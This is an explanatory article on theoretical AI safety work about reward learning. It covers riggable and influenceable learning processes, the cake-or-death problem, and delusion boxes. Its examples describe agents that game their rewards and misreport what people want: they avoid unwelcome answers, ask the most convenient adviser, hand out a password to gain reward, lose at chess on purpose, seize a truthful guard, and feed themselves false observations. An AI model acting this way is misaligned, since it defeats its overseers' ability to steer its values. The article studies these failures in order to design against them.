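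The agent has 36 states, since it can be on any of 12 squares and in any of three conditions (settled on banker, settled on doctor, or undecided). The researchers trained it with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the table after every move. They used an exploration rate of 0.1, repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up, and averaged the results.

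In one set-up, both parents always say "doctor". The trained agent asks neither of them and walks straight to the money. Its own formula values this route at 1/2 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but under the doctor function, which both parents would have confirmed, the route earns −0.1. The researchers' comparison agent, which follows the answer the mother would have given, learned to go straight to the stethoscope, which earns 0.9.

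The paper gives the scores for the money and for the correct route. The other figures in this table follow from the same rules.

| Route | Score by the agent's own formula | Score by the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the father, then get the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask the mother, then get the stethoscope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.9 |

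The agent gives its lowest score to the route that is best by the doctor function. Going straight to the stethoscope counts for only half its value because the agent hasn't asked, and asking first wastes at least two moves. The agent would still make that trip without the money there, since 0.7 is more than 0.4.

The agent in this experiment doesn't need to be able to reason about its parents. Asking led to low scores in every episode, so the agent learned by trial and error to stop asking. But the researchers chose the rewards and the starting weights, and the refusal follows from those by simple arithmetic. The result confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policy that is best according to the formula, but it doesn't show how often designers would build a learning process like this one.

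### When is an answer worth avoiding?

The grid experiments cover only cases where a given parent is certain to say "banker", certain to say "doctor" or equally likely to say either. A simple curve shows what happens in between. Let *q* be the weight on the banker function, and suppose for now that moves are free. An agent that will learn nothing more can go for the money, worth 10*q*, or the stethoscope, worth 1 − *q*. The best it can do is

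W(*q*) = max(10*q*, 1 − *q*).

This curve starts at 1 when *q* is 0, dips slightly until *q* reaches 1/11, and then climbs steeply to 10. The chord, a straight line between the curve's two ends, has height 1 + 9*q*. This height is the average reward of an agent that is about to find out which function applies, when the chance of "banker" is *q*.

The chord is never below the curve, because the curve is convex (it bends upwards). The gap between them is the value of information. At *q* = 1/2, for example, the chord is at 5.5 and the curve is at 5, so learning the answer is worth 0.5. The agent gains this because it can pick up the stethoscope when the money would earn nothing.

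When the banker weight is above 1/11, the slope of the curve gives the agent a different incentive, to raise the weight and avoid anything that would lower it. Each increase of 0.1 in the weight raises the agent's expected reward by 1, even if the agent has learned nothing.

For an agent whose weights match its predictions, a question has no slope effect on average, because the possible gains and losses in weight cancel out. The child's weights don't match its predictions. Before it asks, its banker weight is 1/2, and not asking is worth W(1/2) = 5. Suppose it expects to hear "banker" with probability *p*, and asking costs *c*. Then asking is worth 1 + 9*p* − *c*, and the child asks only when

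1 + 9*p* − *c* > 5, which means *p* > (4 + *c*)/9.

This threshold is calculated from the paper's numbers, but the paper doesn't state it. If asking adds no moves, the child asks only when the chance of "banker" is above 4/9, or about 44%. On the grid, asking the father adds two moves, so *c* is 0.2 and the threshold rises to about 47%. Asking the mother adds four moves, which raises it to about 49%. This agrees with the experiment in which both answers were equally likely, where the agent learned to ask the father, for an expected reward of 5.2, instead of going straight to the money for 4.9.

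The threshold also shows that the child will refuse questions whose answers it doesn't know. Suppose the chance of "banker" is 30%. An agent that gave the banker function a weight of 0.3 would expect 3 without asking and 3.7 after asking, so it would give up as much as 0.7 reward for the answer. The child's weight is still 0.5, so it expects 5 without asking and 3.7 after, and would give up as much as 1.3 to avoid the answer. The information still adds 0.7 to its expected reward, but the expected fall in the banker weight from 0.5 to 0.3 subtracts 2.

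The size of the rewards also matters. With equal starting weights, an agent that ignores the harder function gets half the reward the easier one gives. If it is certain that asking would commit it to the harder function, it will refuse to ask, even with no penalty for asking, when the easier function gives more than twice as much reward. Three deaths against one cake meets this condition, and so does 10 against 1. If the agent could cause only one and a half deaths in the time it takes to bake a cake, it would ask.

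The child's refusal therefore depends partly on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in the doctor function by 6 doesn't change which career scores highest under that function, or by how much relative to the function's own scale. But the child would now get 6 for asking and hearing "doctor", which is more than 5, so it would ask. A designer could try to avoid this problem by rescaling each function so that the best achievable result is always 1. The child would then have a new reason to ask, because moving from a weight of 1/2 to certainty would double its expected reward even when it already knew the answer.

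### Where the starting weights come from

Armstrong and colleagues call a weight of 1/2 for each function the "most obvious default" for an agent that hasn't asked anyone. The child in the "doctor" experiment has these weights even though it knows what its parents would say, so they don't necessarily express ignorance. In a comment under *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, the post's author makes the same point about cake and death. An agent that starts at 50-50 and then believes the programmer seems to be updating a prior, but it can still steer the result.

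Other starting weights give different results. If the banker function starts with weight *d*, not asking is worth W(*d*), and the calculation is otherwise the same. These are the results when the question is free:

| Banker weight before asking | Value of not asking | The child asks if the chance of "banker" is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | above 0 |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | above 17% |
| 1/2 | 5 | above 44% |
| 3/4 | 7.5 | above 72% |
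| 1 | 10 | never high enough |

The threshold moves with the starting weight and is always a little below it, except in the first and last rows, where the two are equal. The gap comes from the value of information, which can outweigh a slightly unwelcome prediction but not a very unwelcome one. With a starting weight of 1/2, for instance, the child will tolerate a chance of "banker" as low as about 44%.

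A starting weight of 0 prevents the refusal. The child treats itself as a future doctor until someone tells it otherwise, so asking can't make it worse off if the question carries no penalty. If it is certain that both parents would say "doctor", it goes straight to the stethoscope, as it should. But to choose this weight, the designer would have to know in advance that the doctor function was harder to satisfy. In the cake-or-death example, the corresponding choice is to value only cake until the programmer says otherwise.

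Another option is to give no reward, under either function, to an agent that hasn't asked. The child would then ask whenever the cost was below 1 + 9*p*, even if it already knew the answer. It would no longer refuse to learn, but it might incur a high cost without learning anything.

The most promising choice is to set each starting weight equal to the child's prediction. If there is a 30% chance that a parent would say "banker", the banker function gets a weight of 0.3. The child then never has a reason to refuse a question when asking loses it no reward, and the most reward it will give up to ask is exactly what the information is worth. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* made a similar suggestion, that an agent that doesn't ask should use the weights it would expect to have after asking. As the commenter recognised, this is less straightforward with several advisers. If the mother would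 say "banker" and the father "doctor", the designer has to decide whose answer sets the weights for a child that asks neither.

### Stopping just short of certainty

Partway through an investigation, the weights can also fail to reflect what the agent already knows. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. Its designers tell it to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and accept the answer.

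This sounds like a responsible way to find something out, but it can give the agent a reason to stop checking. Suppose the agent is almost certain that the red guard is the truthful one and thinks this guard will probably say "cake". Deaths are easier to produce than cakes. What the agent has learned so far hasn't changed its reward weights, because the rule only applies once it is sure. If it checks once more, it will have to ask the guard and will probably have to make cakes.

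With the payoffs from the earlier example, when "cake" is almost certain, finishing the investigation is worth a little over 1 and stopping is worth 1.5, so the agent stops. If it is powerful enough, it could instead take control of the truthful guard and force him to say "death". It would have plenty of time to arrange this, since its weights don't change while it remains slightly unsure.

Lowering the standard of proof to 95% confidence would give the agent the same reason to stop at 94%. The problem is the sudden jump in the weights. If they moved gradually with the agent's beliefs about the guards and their likely answers, the agent would already have a high weight on cake by the time it was nearly certain, and it would gain nothing by leaving early. The post adds that an agent combining Bayesian updating with function approximation, which replaces exact probabilities with estimates,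 may also be exploitable.

### Answers that mix facts and values

An agent may refuse to learn even when the average weight on each function stays the same. Armstrong shows this with another version of cake or death. The agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but it will find out before it has to choose. It can then make three of the easier one or one of the other. Each function has a weight of 1/2, so the agent expects to make three of the easier one, for a reward of 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

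Now suppose the agent expects a reliable source to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". Once it also finds out which option is hard, it will know which reward function is correct and will make one of whatever that function rewards, for a reward of 1, so it would rather not hear the statement.

This doesn't show up in the average weights. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, so the expected weight on each function is 1/2 whether or not the agent listens. But listening does change the weights in each particular case. If cakes turn out to be easy, for example, hearing the statement lowers the agent's weight on the cake function from 1/2 to 0.

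A commenter on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* objected that learning an action is worth less than expected is just ordinary bad news. If an agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person tells it the answer is 0.1, it has no reason to wish it hadn't found out. The reply was that an ordinary agent has a single utility function throughout, while a value learner follows a changing mixture that lacks some of the same properties. Hearing the news doesn't lower what the action was worth to an ordinary agent, but a value learner that avoids hearing it keeps a mixture under which the easy option still earns half its full reward.

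Armstrong therefore strengthened his condition to require that the agent's expected weights be the same whatever it does, both overall and given any particular fact, such as "cakes are easy". Such an agent can't gain by avoiding the statement, because if it knows it would be told that the hard option is the moral one, its weights already reflect this. He was unsure how to build such an agent, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

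## Why would an agent ask what it already knows, or act as if it knew what it does not?

The learning process that makes an agent avoid an answer it doesn't want also gives it a reason to ask for an answer it does want, even when it already knows that answer. Some agents can also gain by deciding the answer themselves.

### A long walk to hear "banker"

In one version of the grid experiment, Armstrong and colleagues made the mother always say "banker" and the father always say "doctor". The trained agent walks two squares east to the mother, hears "banker", then walks back and collects the money, earning 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 in five moves. The money is next to the agent's starting square, so going straight there would have earned 9.9 under the banker reward function.

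The agent's own formula still gives the direct route only 4.9. Visiting the mother takes four extra moves, which lowers the reward by 0.4, but it adds 5 by raising the banker weight from 1/2 to 1. The comparison agent, which uses the answer the mother would give, learned to go straight to the money.

The paper gives the scores for the two routes to the money under the banker function. The other figures follow from its rules.

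| Route | Score by the agent's own formula | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the money | 4.9 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the mother, then get the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Ask the father, then get the stethoscope | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Asking the mother is worse than going straight to the money under both reward functions, yet the agent's formula gives it a much higher value. The loss is small only because the grid is small. With more room and no limit on moves, the agent would accept a trip of 50 moves, since 10 − 5 is still slightly more than 4.9. In the one-step version of the example, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1.

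The agent in this experiment also chooses between two parents who disagree, but it would ask a pointless question even if they agreed. If both parents were certain to say "banker", the agent would visit the father, who is nearer, and earn 9.7 instead of 9.9.

This learning process isn't much use as a safeguard. A designer might want a robot to ask before acting even when it is sure of the answer, in case it is wrong, and would accept some unnecessary questions. But this agent walks to the mother when she is certain to say "banker" and stays away from both parents when they are certain to say "doctor", which is when asking would have changed what it did.

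### The bot that gives away the password

An agent can also make sure it gets the answer it wants by giving that answer to the person it asks. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention a program that has a reason to give users a secret password while nominally asking them for it.

Suppose a bot controls access to the private part of a web forum. It earns reward for admitting authorised users, and it tests whether users are authorised by checking whether they type the password. If the bot can only check what people type, it can't affect the result. Letting it also send one fixed message, "Please enter the password", does no harm. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell each user the password, wait for them to type it and let them in. If one visitor in ten is authorised, this earns the bot ten times as much reward.

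The bot learns nothing from the reply, since it knows the password and has just told the user what to type. A correct password used to be good evidence that the owners had authorised someone, because only authorised people knew it. Once everyone knows the password, typing it is no longer evidence of authorisation, but the reward rule still counts it as evidence.

The password was a poor measure of what the owners wanted, but it worked well enough until the bot could write its own messages. The owners could easily overlook such a change, because it adds a useful ability and doesn't alter the reward rule.

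### Setting the switch at random

The password bot waits for someone to answer, but a learning process may also let an agent produce the answer itself. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that ignores the two guards, writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and takes the writing as the truth. With the earlier payoffs, it would write "death" and expect 3, compared with 1.5 if it left the question open.

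That agent steers its learning toward one reward function. An agent can also gain by settling at random which reward function it learns, even when neither is easier to satisfy.

Suppose a household robot can either tidy or cook, and a switch determines which chore earns reward. The owner will be home in an hour to set the switch and is equally likely to choose either chore. The robot can wait for the owner or toss a coin to set the switch now. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post on the theory behind the 2020 paper, describes the same choice abstractly. It treats the random setting as a sort of artificial learning, which agents turn to when the real learning process is slow or incomplete.

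Suppose the robot has two hours. An hour spent on the chore that counts is worth 1, an hour on the other chore is worth 0, and the owner won't change a switch that is already set. If the robot waits, it has to guess which chore to do in the first hour and earns 0.5 on average. It then does the right chore in the second hour, for an expected total of 1.5. If it tosses the coin, it knows from the start which chore will count and earns 2.

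The coin toss serves the owner's wishes less well than waiting does. The coin has a 50% chance of matching what the owner would have chosen. If it matches, both hours are useful, and if it doesn't, neither is. The expected value to the owner is therefore 1, compared with 1.5 if the robot waits.

The robot's extra 0.5 is exactly what it would gain by learning the owner's choice at the start. The formula assigns the coin toss the same value because in both cases the weights move to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The child choosing a career could gain in the same way, without learning any more about what its parents think, if its learning process counted a coin toss as an answer.

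### The nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested a less obvious case in which the agent gets a real answer from a real person. All four combinations of answers are equally likely, so the mother's answer doesn't help predict the father's. The trained agent asks the father, who is nearer, and earns 5.2 on average. Asking the mother takes two more moves and earns 5.0 on average.

The researchers count the mother's answer as the correct one. By that standard, the agent does well only when the parents agree, which happens half the time and gives an average of 5.2. When they disagree, the agent collects an object that earns nothing under the correct function and loses 0.3 for its moves. The true average is 1/2 × 5.2 + 1/2 × (−0.3) = 2.45. The agent gives up more than half of the 5.0 it could have earned by asking the mother to gain 0.2 by its own formula.

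The agent would even have done better by not asking. Going straight to the money is worth 4.9 by the mother's standard, because there is a 50% chance that she favours banking. The father's answer tells the agent nothing about what she wants, but it makes the agent settle for the stethoscope half the time.

How much this matters depends on how often the parents agree. If the father gives the mother's answer with probability *r*, and each parent is still equally likely to say either word, asking him is worth

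5.2*r* − 0.3(1 − *r*) = 5.5*r* − 0.3

by the mother's standard. This is more than 5.0 only when *r* is above about 96%. The agent's own formula gives 5.2 whatever *r* is, so it would save the two moves even if the father disagreed with the mother every time.

The mother's answer is correct here only because the researchers chose it as their standard. Either parent's answer counts in the learning process, and a designer who didn't mind which of them answered would have no objection. The harm comes when a designer wants a particular person's judgement but writes a rule that allows a substitute, because the agent will then consult whoever is easiest to reach.

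### Playing chess to lose

The average weights can also stay the same when an agent reverses what it was supposed to learn. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. After heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. After tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 1 unless white wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

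An agent that swaps them gets its reward for failing to win as white or for losing as black. Losing deliberately is much easier than winning, so swapping is the better policy. If the agent would normally score 0.5 against a well-matched opponent, it can expect close to 1 after the swap.

The coin is fair, so the white function has a 50% chance of applying whether or not the agent makes the swap. Conservation of expected evidence therefore holds on average, even though the swap reverses the aim of every game. If the coin came up heads 60% of the time, the swap would lower the white function's average weight from 0.6 to 0.4, and a check on the averages would reveal it.

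The example of the household robot's switch illustrates what the averages leave out. Suppose the robot could also rewire the switch so that each setting selected the other chore. This table gives the final weight on tidying under each policy, averaged over heads and tails for the coin toss.

| What the owner would choose | Robot waits | Robot tosses a coin | Robot rewires the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
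| Tidying | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The bottom row is the same for all three policies, and a condition on the average weights depends only on that row. The owner cares about the rows above it, which show whether the robot's reward matches what the owner wants. With waiting, the reward always matches. With the coin toss, it is unrelated to what the owner wants, and with the rewired switch, it is always for the wrong chore.

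As with the statement that "the moral value is the hard one", the agent's expected reward depends on the weights in each case, not only on their averages. The chess agent makes sure the weight always falls on the result it can easily bring about from its side of the board. The white function still applies in half the games, but now those are the games the agent plays as black.

### The delusion box

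An agent can also deceive itself when its reward function is fixed. A critical comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose only reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. The agent can't influence the weight on this function, which is always 1, but it still has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by means such as drugs.

If a reward function measures only what the agent observes, an agent that can alter its own observations doesn't need the teacher. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this possibility with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box first. At each step, the agent gives the box a small program that can leave the observation alone, change part of it or replace it entirely. The agent doesn't know about the box at first,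 but Ring and Orseau assume it has by then explored enough to be fairly confident the box exists.

Ring and Orseau defined their agents by giving four different aims to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer could run it exactly, but it is useful for working out what an agent with practically unlimited intelligence would do.

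| Agent | What it tries to achieve | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal, which is part of each observation | Sets the signal to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, as soon as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence |
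| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent is the simplest case. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* is above 1/(2 − *r*). Doing better at the real task raises this threshold, which delays the delusion but doesn't prevent it. The threshold is 2/3 if the agent can earn an average of 0.5 honestly, and about 91% if it can earn 0.9.

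*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a function to describe the same trick. The function turns the inner reward, which the agent can't see, into the reward it observes. A sensor stuck at 1 is a function that returns 1 for every inner reward. The agent can then learn nothing about the inner reward from what it observes, because the reading is the same whether it does well or badly.

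For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal in the real environment would take five steps, but two well-chosen observations would satisfy the goal's definition. Faking those observations would be worth eight times as much, so the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than one in eight.

### The agent that predicts everything

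The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If it programs the box to show it the same thing at every step, it predicts every observation correctly and scores as high as an agent with a perfect model of the world, even though it has stopped learning about the world. Its designers might hope that the reward would make it learn how the world works, since a good model of the world makes good predictions.

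Ring and Orseau also argue that this agent will discover the shortcut before it finishes learning its true environment. A predictor of this type makes roughly −log₂ *p* mistakes before it has learned an environment, where *p* is the starting probability it gave that environment. If the true environment had a starting probability of one in a million, that is about 20 mistakes. But to use the shortcut, the agent only needs to learn that its environment has a delusion box. If it gave all such environments together a probability of 1/8, this would take about three mistakes. It can then switch to a predictable input and avoid the rest.

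The reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward signal and still see everything else, but the prediction-seeking agent has to hide the world from itself, because any real observation might surprise it. Hiding becomes a problem in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agents' programs. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent then acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since it gets the maximum reward for as long as its program is intact. The prediction-seeking agent also needs to survive, but it faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it has to look at the world to notice a threat, and looking risks wrong predictions.

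### What a knowledge-seeker does with noise

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its initial beliefs. In a deterministic world, each surprising observation rules out environments that predicted something else, so a very improbable history leaves few possibilities. The box is of little use to this agent. The agent wrote the program that the box runs, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output, and it can't learn from the real environment while the box is replacing its observations.

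Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Bill Hibbard, who replied to them in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker for a different reason, because it concerns an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

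Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proves a result about the learning version, but the result concerns exploration. It shows that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under certain assumptions about how far ahead it looks. This roughly means that in the long run the agent does as well by its own standard as one that knew the environment from the start. The result covers all deterministic computable environments, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

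*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this agent's reason to avoid the box may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations. If the box could show the agent a stream of random patterns, each would be very hard to predict, so the history would become more and more improbable. The agent would then score well without learning anything.

Surprise and learning differ when chance is involved. Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Beside the door is a lamp that shows one of 256 colours at random every second. Trying the door gives one bit of surprise, once. Looking at the lamp gives log₂ 256 = 8 bits every second for as long as the agent keeps looking. But the agent considers each colour equally likely whether or not the door is locked, so it never learns anything about the door from the lamp.

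An agent that seeks entropy, the expected amount of surprise, will therefore watch the lamp. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents based on AIXI, shows this on a small grid with a source of random observations next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third agent, designed to seek information, ignored the noise and explored normally.

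The third agent measures how much it expects an observation to change the probabilities it assigns to possible environments. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced this version and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. The same reasoning should apply to noise from a delusion box, since the agent already knows that its own program produces the noise. The *AIXIjs* demonstration doesn't test this, because its noise comes from the environment and its agents have no delusion box.

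Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that seeking knowledge is a very specialised aim, while people will want agents for many different purposes. For example, a household robot built only to learn would have no reason to wash a mug.

### Caring about the world instead of the observation

Hibbard's own proposal keeps ordinary goals but changes what they refer to. The agent first learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the model. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can currently see. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

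An agent built this way gains nothing from a false picture of a clean mug, because its model includes the box and the dirty mug behind the picture. Hibbard supports the idea with two simple examples and acknowledges that he hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe things like a mug or a person before the agent has learned its model, and each description must match something in the model the agent later learns.

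A good model of the world doesn't stop an agent that is still learning its reward function from pretending to know what its owner wants. The household robot that tosses a coin knows that it, not the owner, set the switch to "cook", and that the owner may have wanted the house tidied. But if the learning process gives all the weight to whichever chore the switch selects, the robot will still cook.

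## Which learning processes allow this behaviour?

The child in the parent example always follows the same rule of asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Whether it can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what it believes about its parents. If it is certain they agree, asking either one is an honest way to find out. If it is certain they disagree, choosing a parent means choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge a learning process together with the agent's beliefs.

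### Environments and beliefs

An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment.

In the simplest version of the example, the child asks one parent, hears "banker" or "doctor", and the episode ends. There are four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the answer the father would give. There are also four complete histories, MB, MD, FB and FD, where the first letter is the parent the child asked and the second is the answer the child heard.

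The prior and the policy π together determine the probability of each complete history *h*, written P(*h* | π). After each history, the child updates its beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule, which gives P(μ | *h*). If the mother says "banker", for example, the child can rule out DB and DD, but it doesn't know what the father would have said.

The learning process gives P(*R* | *h*), the weight on reward function *R* at the end of history *h*. The child uses these two probabilities in the formula from the first section to calculate each policy's value.

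Armstrong and colleagues draw this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The policy has an arrow to every action, and the environment has one to every observation. The actions and observations make up the history, which has an arrow to the reward function. The arrows therefore connect the policy to the reward function, so an agent that chooses its policy may also be choosing what will earn it reward.

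### Uninfluenceable learning

In the diagram Armstrong and colleagues prefer, the arrow to the reward function comes from the environment instead of from the history. The agent can still use the history to work out which environment it is in, and so learn about its reward function, but its actions can't change that function.

Formally, a learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(*R* | μ), linking environments to reward functions, such that for every complete history

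P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over environments. Any uncertainty about the reward function then comes from not knowing which environment the agent is in, or from the rule itself leaving the matter open. An earlier definition in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* started from the state of the world before the agent's first action. The agent may be unsure what that state was, but it can't alter it afterwards.

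### Unriggable learning

The second property concerns only averages. Armstrong and colleagues mix the reward functions in proportion to their weights to get one average reward function for each history:

A(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*) · *R*

If both weights are 1/2, for example, this function gives 5.5 where the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the episode, the expected value of A is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. When there are only two different reward functions, this means no policy can change the expected weight on either.

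Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, take the expected weight on *R* under some policy and substitute the definition of uninfluenceable:

Σ P(*h* | π) × [ Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*) ] = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ)

The agent's later probabilities for each environment must average out to its prior, by conservation of expected evidence. The right-hand side therefore doesn't contain the policy. The same argument works from any later point, with the agent's beliefs at that point in place of the prior.

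The condition goes back to Armstrong's demand in 2012 and 2014 that no action should change the expected probability that a utility function is correct. Armstrong wrote this in 2015 as

E(P(*u* is correct) | *a*) = P(*u* is correct)

for every utility function *u* and every action *a*. He compared it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that an agent that knows what its future probabilities will be should adopt them now. The version for values says that an agent that knows what its values will be should already have them. Philosophers had considered this idea too. Ryan Carey, commenting on a later post by Armstrong, pointed out that Frank Arntzenius had described roughly the same condition under the name "Weak Desire Reflection".

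### Why the timing of a question matters

A learning process only has to supply weights at the end of an episode. If the process is unriggable, the expected final result is the same whatever the agent does next, so a designer can use that expectation as the average reward function at any earlier moment. The average reward function is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

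A 2018 forum post, *Reward function learning*, shows what can happen without this property. A robot can cook or wash, and a lever determines which chore counts. Until the robot moves the lever, each chore has a weight of 1/2. The robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking". The trip to the lever gets no work done, but it makes the pizzas count in full. If each pizza is worth 1 and the trip subtracts 0.4 from the score, the robot scores 1 by stopping after the pizzas and 1.6 by going on to the lever.

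The post then replaces the lever with the robot's owner, who is equally likely to want either chore. If the robot has already cooked the pizzas, asking the owner is as likely to make them worthless as to make them count in full. Their expected value stays at 1, so the trip would gain the robot nothing and lose it 0.4. Asking is useful before the robot starts work, when the answer can still affect which chore it does.

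The lever also creates a problem for Q-learning, the training method used in the grid experiments. Q-learning credits an action with the reward it earns at the time, and a pizza counts for only half when the robot cooks it. The child on the grid did not have this problem because its two reward functions differed only on the last move, when the weights were final.

### One rule and three beliefs

Armstrong and colleagues give the child three different priors and leave its rule unchanged.

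| What the child believes | Expected banker weight after asking the mother | Expected banker weight after asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Any of the four, with probability 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

With the first prior, the parents agree, so the environment can determine the reward function. BB corresponds to the banker function and DD to the doctor function. The child can find out which of the two environments it is in by asking either parent.

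The second prior gives the same averages, but no rule linking environments to reward functions can produce the child's weights. After MB, the environments BB and BD are equally likely, and the weight on the banker function is 1. Two probabilities can only average 1 if both are 1, so any such rule must give the banker function probability 1 in BD. After FD, BD and DD are equally likely, and the weight on the doctor function is 1, so the rule must also give the doctor function probability 1 in BD. This is impossible because the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

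This contradiction doesn't depend on the four environments being equally likely. It arises whenever the child gives any probability to its parents disagreeing.

With the third prior, the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues say that this isn't really a learning process, since the child picks its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

More generally, the mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). Asking the mother instead of the father therefore raises the expected banker weight by P(BD) − P(DB). If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2, which with rewards of 10 and 1 increases the child's expected reward by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The process is unriggable only when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

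### Effects in each case and on average

In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Carey suggested another way to distinguish the two properties, using two terms from the study of cause and effect. An individual treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to one patient, and an average treatment effect is the average of these differences over all patients. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects everyone.

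Carey guessed that an uninfluenceable process is one where the agent's decision has no individual effect on the reward function, while an unriggable process only needs the average effect to be zero. In the parent example, the decision is to ask the mother instead of the father.

| Environment | Banker weight if the child asks the mother | Banker weight if it asks the father | Effect of asking the mother instead |
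|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BD | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| DB | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the parents always agree, only the first and last rows are possible, and the effect is zero in both. If all four environments are equally likely, the +1 and −1 average to zero. Carey's reading fits this example exactly, but in a longer episode the average effect would also have to be zero from every later point.

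As with the household robot's switch, an agent can do something drastic without changing the average. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, lists several actions that leave the expected weights unchanged when human answers determine an agent's values and both answers are equally likely. The agent could ask casually, ask emphatically or not ask. It could also build a robot that rewires people's brains at random to give one answer or the other, or one that finds out what people were going to say and rewires them to say the opposite.

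Armstrong's stronger condition from the cake-or-death examples, which must also hold given any particular fact *f*, can be written as

E(P(*u* is correct | *f*, *a*)) = P(*u* is correct | *f*)

For the child, let *f* be the fact that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Given *f*, the banker weight will be 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father. The opposite disagreement no longer cancels out this difference, so the process fails the test.

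An earlier form of the condition came from what Armstrong called the "ultra-sophisticated" cake or death problem, in which an agent avoids hearing that "the moral value is the hard one". It required the expected probability of any logical combination of facts and values to be the same whatever the agent does, as long as its actions don't affect the facts. One such combination is "either cake is hard and right, or death is hard and right". Its probability is 1 for an agent that hears the statement and 1/2 for one that avoids it, even though cake and death each have an expected weight of 1/2 in both cases.

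*Uninfluenceable learning agents* connects cake or death with the later terms. Rigging corresponds to the simpler version, where the agent knows what the programmer would say, and influence corresponds to the ultra-sophisticated version. So an uninfluenceable process is one that would remain unriggable whatever background facts the agent knew.

### Turning one property into the other

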